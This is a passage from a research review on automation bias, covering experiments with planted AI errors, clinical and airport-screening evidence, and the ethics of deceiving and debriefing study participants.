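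The most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points, the largest drop of any group, yet Hedman and colleagues conclude that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They seem to base this on the group's "automation bias" score of 0.9, which they treat as harmless because it is below 1. But the score is the number of correct diagnoses people gave up divided by the number they kept, so 0.9 means that these physicians gave up nearly half of their correct diagnoses.

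Experience may still have helped a little, as the share given up falls steadily down the table. But the gap between the students and the most experienced physicians is based on roughly 130 diagnoses of three photographs, and its margin of error is at least ±17 points. The photographs were also unusually hard. Without advice, the students were right 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options, so they had little accuracy to lose.

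The AI did not cause all of the changed diagnoses. When the AI agreed with a right diagnosis, participants still changed it to a wrong one 9% of the time, so they would presumably have changed some diagnoses on the hard photographs whatever the AI advised.

Expertise protected people more clearly in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, where wrong suggestions reduced accuracy much less among the most experienced radiologists than among the least experienced. Expertise probably protects people only if it makes them better at the cases in front of them. Without advice, the most experienced physicians in the ear study were right on 69% of all 21 photographs, not far above the students' 64%. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had trained in evaluating AI output but still did worse with planted errors than with good advice.

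Skill can also make the same aid more harmful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) followed a pool of online raters who checked whether sentences were factually accurate. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. In an earlier round, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence on sentences where it was unsure did not significantly change raters' accuracy. In the last round, it made them significantly less accurate than having no aid. The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, so following it could hurt raters' accuracy more as they improved.

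### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied experience with AI rather than experience with the task, surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

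Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from questions about knowledge, familiarity and use. People with the lowest scores switched their answer after the AI's recommendation about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

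The researchers counted switches to right and wrong recommendations together, though, so switching doesn't measure overreliance here. People with the strongest background in AI may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may have ignored good and bad advice alike. The researchers could check which, since they knew whether each recommendation was right.

The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

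Respondents in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, with no time limit and nothing hidden, where guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice on it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior military personnel who would do this job, but trained personnel would presumably do much better, and respondents switched to the AI's answer about one percentage point less often for each extra practice round they got right.

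### Rewards and real consequences

Paying participants for right answers tests whether they try harder for money, but it does not reproduce a workplace, where errors often harm someone else. A doctor who misses a child's infection loses little compared with the child, but does all the work of checking.

Recruiting professionals does not create real stakes. The Swedish physicians gave their diagnoses in an anonymous questionnaire that paired every photograph with the same fictional toddler, so no child would go untreated if they were wrong. Likewise, telling survey respondents that an aircraft may be hostile describes a high-stakes situation, but their answers have no such consequences.

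To test the effect of pay, researchers can randomly vary the bonus both with and without the aid, as Marcoccia and colleagues did. The groups without the aid show how much of any improvement comes from trying harder at the task. Researchers can also test several bonus sizes. If acceptance of wrong advice stops falling as the bonus grows, the remaining errors are probably not due to a lack of motivation.

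Accountability is closer to a real consequence, because people at work usually have to answer for their decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. Researchers can create accountability by telling a random half of participants that they will have to justify their answers to a supervisor.

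Researchers can measure the effect of real consequences only by studying decisions that somebody will act on. They could randomly show or withhold a working aid on live cases and compare the decisions with what later turned out to be true. They would need many cases, because a good aid rarely errs. They would also need to check whether the people who agree to take part are more careful than their colleagues.

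## Do results with planted errors hold in real work?

Experiments with planted errors can show that people sometimes follow wrong advice when they would have done better alone. To estimate how often this does harm at work, researchers also need to know how often the aid errs there and whether somebody later catches the mistake.

Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year with an AI aid. The number of harmful mistakes that the aid causes is

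scans × error rate × share of errors that mislead the reader × share that nobody catches

Suppose also that the hospital knows only that the aid's error rate is between 1% and 5%, that its errors mislead readers 20% to 60% of the time, and that 25% to 75% of the resulting mistakes go uncaught. There could then be anywhere from 5 to 225 uncaught mistakes a year. If a perfect experiment found that errors mislead readers 30% of the time, the range would narrow only to between about 8 and 113. Even then, the hospital would have to assume that the aid misleads its own staff as often as it misled the participants.

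### Radiologists with a real AI system

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, planted no errors. They gave 227 professional radiologists a working AI system's predictions for the chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists worked remotely, as many do in their jobs, on a screen much like their usual one. For each condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some readings came with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

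By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, much less than its accuracy justified. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". This finding seems to contradict the experiments in which people accept at least half of an aid's errors.

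The researchers describe the radiologists' behaviour with a model based on log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

final log-odds = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × own log-odds

An ideal reasoner with two independent sources of evidence would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist working alone puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. The ideal reasoner would raise that estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise it only to 34%.

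But the AI and the radiologist looked at the same X-ray, so their evidence was not independent. The model that best fits the data assumes that radiologists ignored this overlap. If the AI's prediction was based on a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 20%. Moving to 34% is then too much, though it would be too little if the AI had detected something new. Radiologists can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still let it mislead them in particular cases.

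The average effect of zero also combines large effects in both directions. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a middling probability. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by whether their theory predicted that the AI would help. On the quarter of readings where the theory predicted help, the AI brought radiologists 0.111 closer to the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other three-quarters, it moved them 0.033 to 0.043 further away. Weighted by their share of readings, the gains and losses were each about 0.027.

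The apparent contradiction with planted-error experiments comes partly from the different outcomes measured. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy over all readings, so neglecting good advice lowered radiologists' accuracy, but it doesn't affect an overreliance rate.

The AI's errors probably also looked different from planted ones. A scripted aid often gives wrong answers with as much certainty as right ones. This AI gave probabilities, so radiologists could see that a prediction of 40% was uncertain. That doesn't seem to have protected them, since those middling predictions were the ones that made them less accurate.

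Researchers could use the same data to calculate an ordinary switch rate for natural errors, because 68 of the radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI. They could take the cases in which a radiologist was right alone and the AI favored the wrong answer, and count how often the radiologist's decision changed with the AI. They would have to subtract the changes that radiologists make anyway when they read an X-ray twice.

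### What the laboratory leaves out

Even this experiment used past patients, so the answers did not affect anyone's treatment. Most experiments on overreliance are further from practice. The table shows how the usual differences between experiments and practice probably affect the share of an aid's errors that people accept.

| In the laboratory | At work | The laboratory rate is probably |
|---|---|---|
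| One session or a few | Months or years with the same aid | Too low |
| One task | Several tasks and interruptions | Too low |
| Clear cases | Unclear cases and poor data | Too low, partly because people also do worse alone |
| Nobody to ask | Colleagues who may catch an error | Too high, if the colleagues judge independently |
| Only what is on the screen | Records and earlier results | Too high, if people consult them |
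| Participants know researchers are watching | Less observation | Too low, on weak evidence |

In the flight-simulator studies, people monitored a reliable system less well the longer they used it. People's skills may also fade with long use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in patients or workload could explain some of that drop, because the study only compared two periods. But an hour-long experiment can't detect this kind of loss.

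The evidence on single tasks is better, because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh directly tested how much other work distracts people from an aid's failures. Experiments that show one piece of advice at a time remove that distraction.

Researchers also tend to leave out messy cases. Agarwal and colleagues excluded poor-quality X-rays and chose only patients with no earlier X-rays. A blurred image makes an AI's mistake harder to see, but it also makes the diagnosis harder without AI. Adding such cases would raise the raw rate at which people accept wrong advice, but might not raise the excess over an unaided baseline.

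In the *Beyond AI advice* simulation, a second person stopped only about half of the AI's wrong answers. If a reader accepts half of an aid's errors and a second person stops half of those, a quarter still get through. The aid may also replace the second person. In a Swedish trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% compared with the standard practice of two radiologists reading each one.

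Agarwal and colleagues directly varied whether radiologists saw a patient's clinical history. Radiologists who saw it came about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. As far as the experiment could tell, the history helped about as much with the AI as without it, so there is no sign that it gave special protection against the AI's mistakes.

Being watched may affect professionals less than it seems. The radiologists in the study were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so they seem to have put in about as much effort as they would at work. But even with similar accuracy, people could be warier of an AI's advice in a study than on an ordinary day.

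Some of these influences raise the rate and others lower it, and the estimates for most are rough, so researchers can't convert a laboratory rate into a workplace rate with a fixed correction.

### Strong, mediocre and poor AI performance

In Joint Activity Testing, researchers measure how people perform with an AI as the cases get more challenging, including cases on which the AI does badly, rather than estimating one rate of overreliance. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, aim to anticipate how people and machine will cope with situations that nobody has tested.

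Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published their largest test in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Earlier tests had mostly involved 20 to 30 people.

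Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They always saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, as a percentage, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. A good participant would be more concerned about the patients who went on to have an emergency than about those who didn't.

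*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotating the predictions made no significant difference.

These percentages compare how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies with and without the AI. Suppose that without the AI, their average concern is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If performance is the size of this gap, a 60% improvement widens it to 4.8 points. A 100% loss closes it, and a 110% loss means participants are slightly more concerned about non-emergencies than emergencies.

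The algorithm seems to have made these errors by itself, since the researchers report that it struggled with cases that nurses handled easily without it. The common objection that natural errors fall on cases people would have got wrong anyway therefore doesn't apply here.

The result is less certain across cases because there were only ten. The figure for the most misleading predictions must therefore depend on very few patients, and having 462 participants can't make up for that. Nearly all the participants were also students, although the analysis adjusted for clinical experience.

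A test like this still needs an estimate of how often the AI performs badly. Suppose every prediction is either very good, with a gain of 60%, or very misleading, with a loss of 108%. The gains and losses cancel out if 36% of predictions are misleading. If only 2% are, participants do about 57% better on average, even though they do worse than chance on those 2%. The researchers argue for reporting strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, because the average would hide those failures. That makes sense in an intensive-care unit, where one missed emergency can matter more than many small improvements.

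### Planting test items in live work

Airports already plant test items in live work. Software projects prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of real passengers' bags and logs whether the screener notices them. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle of this method, called threat image projection, to earlier ideas about radar monitors and industrial inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

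The screeners know that the system tests them, but not which bags carry a projected image. When they press a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately tells them whether it projected the item. If it did, they examine the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on these tests, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. According to TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration uses the tests to evaluate its officers and plan their training.

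Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared on 2.9% of bags. To check whether screeners' scores on these images reflected real ability, they compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

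Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests. Those whose projection scores were one standard deviation above average had about 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners did better on projected images than on the covert tests. Buser and colleagues suggest this is because some projected images look unrealistic and are too easy to spot. This fits an earlier study, where screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. The scores can therefore show which screeners are better, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners would catch.

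Threat projection tests whether people find a planted object, not whether they follow wrong advice. To test reliance on AI in the same way, a hospital or company would have to plant wrong advice among the real advice. It couldn't alter the advice on a live case, because the right answer may not be known yet and somebody might act on the wrong one. A safer method is to add solved cases to the queue, each with advice the researchers have prepared, and cancel the worker's decisions on these cases before they take effect.

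This would suit work that arrives on a screen, such as reading scans or reviewing documents. It would be much harder on a hospital ward, where doctors would notice that a planted patient wasn't real. Some solved cases should come with right advice, so that the test also measures underreliance and workers who recognise a planted case can't infer that its advice is wrong. Researchers would also need to replace the cases regularly. At the airport, average scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images.

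Planting errors also changes the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. If an aid errs on 1% of cases and the researchers add wrong advice on another 2%, workers meet three times as many errors as before and will probably watch more closely. Airports want this effect because screeners tend to miss rare threats, but it prevents the test from showing how workers would behave without planted errors. Workers may also relax once the system reveals a planted item. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the system reports that it holds no projected image.

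Scoring individuals reliably also takes many test items. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. By the formula they used, 20 items would give a reliability of 0.32. If a doctor sees AI advice on 20 cases a day and 3% of the cases are planted, 100 test items would take about 167 working days. A department that only wants an average for all its staff needs far fewer items per person.

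### Evidence from hospitals and courts

Natural errors at work often become known only when they do damage. The case of the lawyers who filed six invented citations shows that overreliance happens outside the laboratory. But court records leave out lawyers who looked up an invented case and deleted it, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such errors lawyers accept.

Hospitals can have the opposite problem, where a weak aid goes unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning model that was already in use when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would have ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the review, routine use had not revealed the problem. Staff can recognise a warning that contradicts what they see in a patient, but it is much harder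 to notice that a model is poor overall.

Trials of working systems usually measure outcomes for all patients together. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning tool for hospital patients. Patients the tool monitored went home more than half a day sooner on average and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. Some of those extra transfers could have been timely rescues, and others responses to false alarms. The outcomes suggest the tool helped on balance, but they don't show what nurses did when it was wrong.

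The Swedish mammography trial comes closer, because some of its outcomes reflect missed cancers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. If radiologists had often trusted the AI when it wrongly rated a mammogram as low risk, interval cancers should have been more common with AI. They occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI.

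In laboratory studies in the same review, by contrast, readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer. Both results can be true if radiologists are likely to overlook cancers that the AI misses, but the AI seldom misses one they would have found alone. To check this, researchers could look up the AI's score and the radiologists' decision at the last screening before each interval cancer. This would show how many of these cancers the AI had rated as low risk, and a fresh reading of the same mammograms without AI would show how many of those a radiologist could have caught.

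## May researchers deceive participants about the aid?

Airport screeners know that some of the weapons on their screens are test images, but not which ones. Participants in experiments on overreliance usually know less. They may not know that researchers planted the errors, that the aid is a script, or how often it is wrong. Ethics codes let researchers mislead participants under certain conditions, one of which is that no honest method would work. An honest method usually works with planted errors, so researchers will find it hard to justify telling participants anything false.

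### Four kinds of concealment

The table lists four things that researchers conceal, from the least misleading to the most.

| What participants do not know | Example | False statement needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which advice is wrong | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick truthfully told students that the aid could fail | No |
| That researchers planted the errors | Dong and colleagues told raters to check the AI's scores but did not mention the planted ones | No |
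| That the aid is a script | Spillner and colleagues showed prewritten answers as an AI's predictions | Yes |
| How accurate the aid is | An aid described as 95% accurate is wrong on a quarter of the cases | Yes |

Every test of overreliance has to conceal which advice is wrong, just as an exam conceals the answers. Concealing that the researchers planted the errors misleads participants more, because they will blame the system for them. Dong and colleagues' raters could have concluded that the AI was often wrong by two points or more, although it rarely made errors that large on its own.

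Presenting a script as an AI adds a false statement about the source of the predictions. Spillner and colleagues also showed some participants explanations for the predictions, including the wrong predictions. At the end, participants learned how many of their decisions had been right. The paper does not mention telling them that the predictions came from a script, though the researchers may have.

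A false accuracy figure can be a minor deception. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute told one group that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. The true error rate was 10 in 60, or 16.7%, which they rounded to make the instructions easier to understand. They could have said "about one in six," which is accurate and just as easy. The gap between stated and true accuracy can also be large, as when researchers vary the stated reliability of an aid that always performs the same way.

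True statements can mislead participants too. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases, and researchers choose 20 cases of which it got four wrong. They could truthfully tell participants that the model is right 95% of the time, but participants would then expect one error and see four. Researchers can also mislead without saying anything. Vicente and Matute kept their AI's errors out of the first ten trials so that participants would not lose trust in it early.

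### Can researchers plant errors honestly?

Researchers could tell participants: "This program will give you advice on each case. Some of the advice is wrong, and we will tell you afterwards which." This is true whether the errors come from a model, an edit or a script, and it leaves out only where they came from.

Such a warning doesn't remove the behaviour that researchers want to study. The students in the flight simulator and in Manzey and colleagues' experiments received truthful warnings, and many still followed the aid when it was wrong. In two experiments, Vicente and Matute had some participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In one experiment, warned participants misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. In the other, the figures were 32% and 35%.

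A warning may therefore lower the estimate by anything from a few points to nearly half. But many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, so the estimate with a warning may be closer to ordinary use.

Researchers can describe a script honestly by asking participants to imagine that its advice comes from an AI. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Research Ethics*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a study in which participants rate photographs of supposed college professors. If the photographs really show the researcher's friends, the researcher can ask participants to imagine that the friends are professors. But an imagined AI may not affect people as a real one would. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment stayed further from the fair mark when they believed that a harsh proposal came from an AI, and nobody knows whether imagining it would have had the same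 effect.

### What the rules require

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's "significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value" justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

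Under the older 1982 version in Athabasca University's *Principle E*, investigators had to look for alternatives to "concealment or deception". Standard 8.07 covers only deception, so it doesn't restrict researchers who merely don't say which advice is wrong.

The APA is revising the whole code. The draft of APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) still bans deception where honest methods would work, but no longer requires the study's value to be "significant". It also makes psychologists responsible for the scientific accuracy of materials they create with AI. Taken literally, that would rule out instructing a chatbot to defend wrong answers, although the drafters presumably did not intend this, since another standard allows it. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for the association's August 2026 convention, still refers to a "current draft", so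 Standard 8.07 remained in force at that point.

In the United States, research that federal agencies conduct or support must also follow the Common Rule. The version in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, current to June 2026, has two provisions under which a study may mislead participants.

Under section 46.116(f), an institutional review board, which is a university's or hospital's ethics committee, can approve a consent form that omits or alters information. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine tests. It must be impracticable without the alteration, and the alteration must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants must receive the missing information afterwards. (A further condition concerns identifiable data.)

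Even when the board alters consent, participants must still receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable person would probably want to know that a study includes false advice about their own health, but might not care about false advice on a logic puzzle. Researchers could leave out the health warning only if the board waived consent altogether, which the section allows on the same conditions.

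The other route, section 46.104(d)(3), exempts brief and harmless behavioural studies from most of the rule if adults agree to take part. If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed to this in advance, knowing that they will be "unaware of or misled" about them. HHS (2017), the US health department, published an advisory committee's examples of what qualifies:

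- Students try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution. This qualifies if they agreed to take part and the data are anonymous, and the example does not mention warning them that anything is hidden.
- Students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team rejects them. This does not qualify, even though they know that researchers are withholding something, because many would feel shame or humiliation.

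Wrong advice on general questions resembles the puzzle. Wrong advice that leads a physician to miss a serious illness in a test case could be closer to the dating app, since the physician may feel humiliated to learn what happened.

Canada's policy for research with humans, the TCPS 2, has rules on deception and debriefing similar to those in the APA code, according to Lumen Learning's research methods textbook. Article 3.7A of the TCPS 2 lets an ethics board approve altered consent if the risk is minimal, the change is unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and researchers could not properly answer their question without it.

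Under all these rules, whether deception is acceptable depends partly on whether the research could be done honestly. Some experiments have measured plenty of overreliance after a truthful warning, which is an argument against deception in later ones. Deception is easier to justify when the false belief is itself under study, as when researchers test whether people follow the same advice more readily if they believe it comes from an AI rather than a colleague.

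### Why economists object

Experimental economists largely refuse to deceive participants, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not publish studies that do. This is mainly because economists pay people according to stated rules, such as a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, and their results mean little if participants doubt the rules. Deception may make a study easier for one laboratory, but the resulting suspicion affects every laboratory that recruits from the same pool.

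Two studies tested whether this happens, with different results. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, deceived some participants in one experiment, told them so, and later invited everyone back for another. Deception significantly changed who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. Barrera and Simpson (2012), in *Much Ado About Deception*, concluded that neither being deceived nor learning of deception second-hand made later results less valid.

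Psychologists can reply that some questions cannot be tested without deception, that a good debriefing limits the damage, and that disciplines could keep separate pools of participants. Separate pools may work on a campus, but they are difficult to maintain online. Spillner and colleagues, Vicente and Matute (for two of their three experiments) and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* all used participants from Prolific. Vicente and Matute excluded people who had taken part in their laboratory's earlier experiments, but this protects only their own results.

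The two disciplines disagree less about overreliance experiments than this dispute suggests. Economists generally object to giving participants false information but not to withholding information, so they could accept an experiment that truthfully warns participants that the advice may be wrong and then gives them wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by giving radiologists a working AI system and studying the errors it made.

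Economists would probably object more to the diagram experiment, even though it used one of their own bidding methods. The researchers randomly assigned how many failures each participant saw, and people who saw more failures bid less to use the tool. If the tool then worked equally well for everyone, these people would have passed up some bids that were worth making. The researchers had ethics approval and debriefed participants, but this did not return the lost winnings. Researchers can fix this by paying all participants the most they could have earned.

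### What participants may take home

Wrong advice can leave people with false beliefs even if nobody lied to them about the study. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' participants read false facts from a scientific article and false prices for attractions in Copenhagen. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial read flawed diagnostic recommendations and would go back to treating patients. The risk from any one physician is small, but the possible harm falls on patients who never agreed to take part.

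Vicente and Matute avoided false medical facts by inventing a disease, the tissue samples and the AI. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells as positive or negative, depending on which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI then gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type, in which one particular colour had a 60–40 majority. The researchers then announced that the AI was off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone.

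In an earlier study with this procedure, the two researchers found that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after the AI was removed. The new experiments tested whether warnings prevent this. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | With the AI's advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
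| 1: told that 80% of advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

Experiment 3 gives the best evidence that people acquired the bias, because it is the only one with an unaided group. After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning made 18 percentage points more errors on these samples than people who had never used it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

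The warning's effect is less certain. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced the acquired bias, since the warned group did not differ significantly from the unaided group once the AI was off. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and at 15% it was exactly halfway between the other two. Its difference from the unaided group would have been significant (p of about 0.04) without the correction for multiple comparisons, so the warning probably prevented only some of the bias.

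Experiment 1 can't show much about acquired bias. Its AI misclassified samples with 40% dark cells, but people in Experiment 3 who never had an AI also misclassified 13% of those. One group in Experiment 1 had the same error rate and another had a lower one, although the participants in the two experiments came from different populations.

The bias also spread to new cases. After the AI was turned off, everyone saw some samples that were half dark and half light, so they had no right answer. In Experiment 2, people who had not been warned classified 66% of these in the direction of the AI's earlier mistakes, compared with 59% for people who had been warned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI leaned towards its mistakes significantly more than people who had not.

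The AI in Experiment 3 was wrong on every sample of one type, and more than 80% of the participants who used it said they had detected errors. On average, users put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. Even so, they finished with more trust in medical AI than people who had never used it, rating it about 6.3 out of 9 against 5.8. Using the faulty aid therefore seems to have slightly raised their trust.

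These were short experiments about an imaginary disease, and participants worked alone immediately after the advice stopped. Whether the bias lasts a week is unknown. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, so an aid can also influence people's own judgment in real work.

### Does debriefing undo the damage?

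Debriefing means telling participants after a study what was hidden from them or false. Telling them that the information was false may not be enough. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false feedback on their performance on a task, then explained that the feedback had been decided in advance. People's impressions of their ability partly survived the explanation. A fuller debriefing, which also described how such impressions persist, generally removed them.

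Participants in overreliance experiments acquire a different kind of false belief, and telling them that "some of the AI's advice was wrong" would only repeat what most of them already knew. If the aid gave false facts, researchers should list each wrong answer the person saw, give the right one, and explain why it is right. If the aid was biased, they should name the type of case it got wrong and let people practise on that type with feedback.

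The draft APA code would ask less of psychologists, telling them to correct misconceptions that participants "express". The 1982 principle in Athabasca University's *Principle H* asked investigators to try to remove any misconceptions that "may have arisen". The older wording suits this research better, because participants who have absorbed an aid's bias without realising it won't know to express it.

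Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023) distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, in which researchers only withhold information. It does not require a debriefing for many studies that use incomplete disclosure. An experiment with planted errors and a truthful warning might fall into this category, but without a debriefing, participants could leave believing the false advice.

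Researchers can test their debriefing with Vicente and Matute's procedure by debriefing a random half of the participants before the unaided samples and the other half after them. If debriefing removed all of the acquired bias, reducing errors from 24% to 6%, about 35 people per group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the reduction. If it removed only half of the bias, they would need about 170 per group.

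Researchers can debrief participants in two stages. False medical or factual advice needs correcting before the participant leaves. There is a case for waiting until data collection ends to reveal that the errors were planted, because participants may tell people who have not yet taken part, especially students on the same course. Standard 8.07 permits this delay.

Researchers also have to debrief participants who drop out. Two of Spillner and colleagues' participants ran out of time, and the platform excluded them automatically. Participants excluded this way never see a debriefing on the last screen, so researchers should also send it as a message.

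If a debriefing explains that the AI was wrong only because the researchers planted the errors, participants may infer that real systems are more reliable than they are. The debriefing should add that real systems also make mistakes, preferably with examples.

### Suspicion and how to test for it

Deception can also damage the experiment. Participants who suspect planted errors may check more carefully than they would at work, and those who guess the purpose may try to produce the result they think the researchers want. Suspicion is common when an aid is often wrong. In Jones and colleagues' study, for example, students thought it likely that somebody had instructed the unreliable chatbot to mislead them.

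To find out whether participants suspected that the errors were planted, researchers can ask a series of questions after the main task, from general to specific. They might begin with "What do you think this study was about?", then ask "Did anything about the advice seem odd?", and finish with "Did you think that we had made some of the advice wrong on purpose?" The last question would suggest the deception to participants if it were asked first.

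The specific question will also lead some people to report a suspicion they didn't have until they read it. A comparison group whose aid makes only natural errors shows how many people report suspicion when no errors were planted. If 30% of that group and 40% of the group with planted errors say they suspected planted errors, planting the errors aroused suspicion in only about 14% of the people who would not have been suspicious anyway (10 ÷ 70).

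Excluding suspicious participants can distort the result. Suppose 100 people each see one planted error and 60 accept it. Afterwards, 20 of the 40 who rejected it say they were suspicious, compared with 3 of the 60 who accepted it. Excluding all 23 raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 74% (57 of 77). But many of the 20 may have become suspicious because they caught the error, in which case the researchers have excluded the most careful participants. It is better to report the rate for everyone, with the rate after exclusions beside it.

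Researchers can measure the largest effect suspicion could have by telling a random group everything except which advice is wrong: "We have put errors into some of this advice to see whether people notice." If that group accepts nearly as many errors as the others, guesses about the study's purpose can't have affected the results much. That result would also show that the experiment didn't need to conceal the planted errors.

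### Natural errors, honest warnings and consent to be misled

Researchers who use a working system with natural errors can describe the aid truthfully. Participants may still believe its mistakes, so they need the same corrections afterwards. Researchers who select the cases that the system got wrong should not quote its usual accuracy without explaining that these cases are not typical.

When the aid's output is scripted or edited, a truthful general warning will usually be enough if researchers describe the aid as a program that displays advice and not as a working AI. They then can't say how people respond when they firmly believe the aid is an AI.

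Researchers have the most freedom when participants consent to be misled. In Northwestern University's sample wording, researchers tell people that they cannot share every detail beforehand, will explain fully afterwards, and will delete the personal information of anyone who then withdraws. This wording may make participants more wary, and people who dislike being misled may decline to take part. Researchers could estimate the effect on wariness by randomly giving half of the participants this wording and the other half only the general warning, then using the same honest procedure for both.

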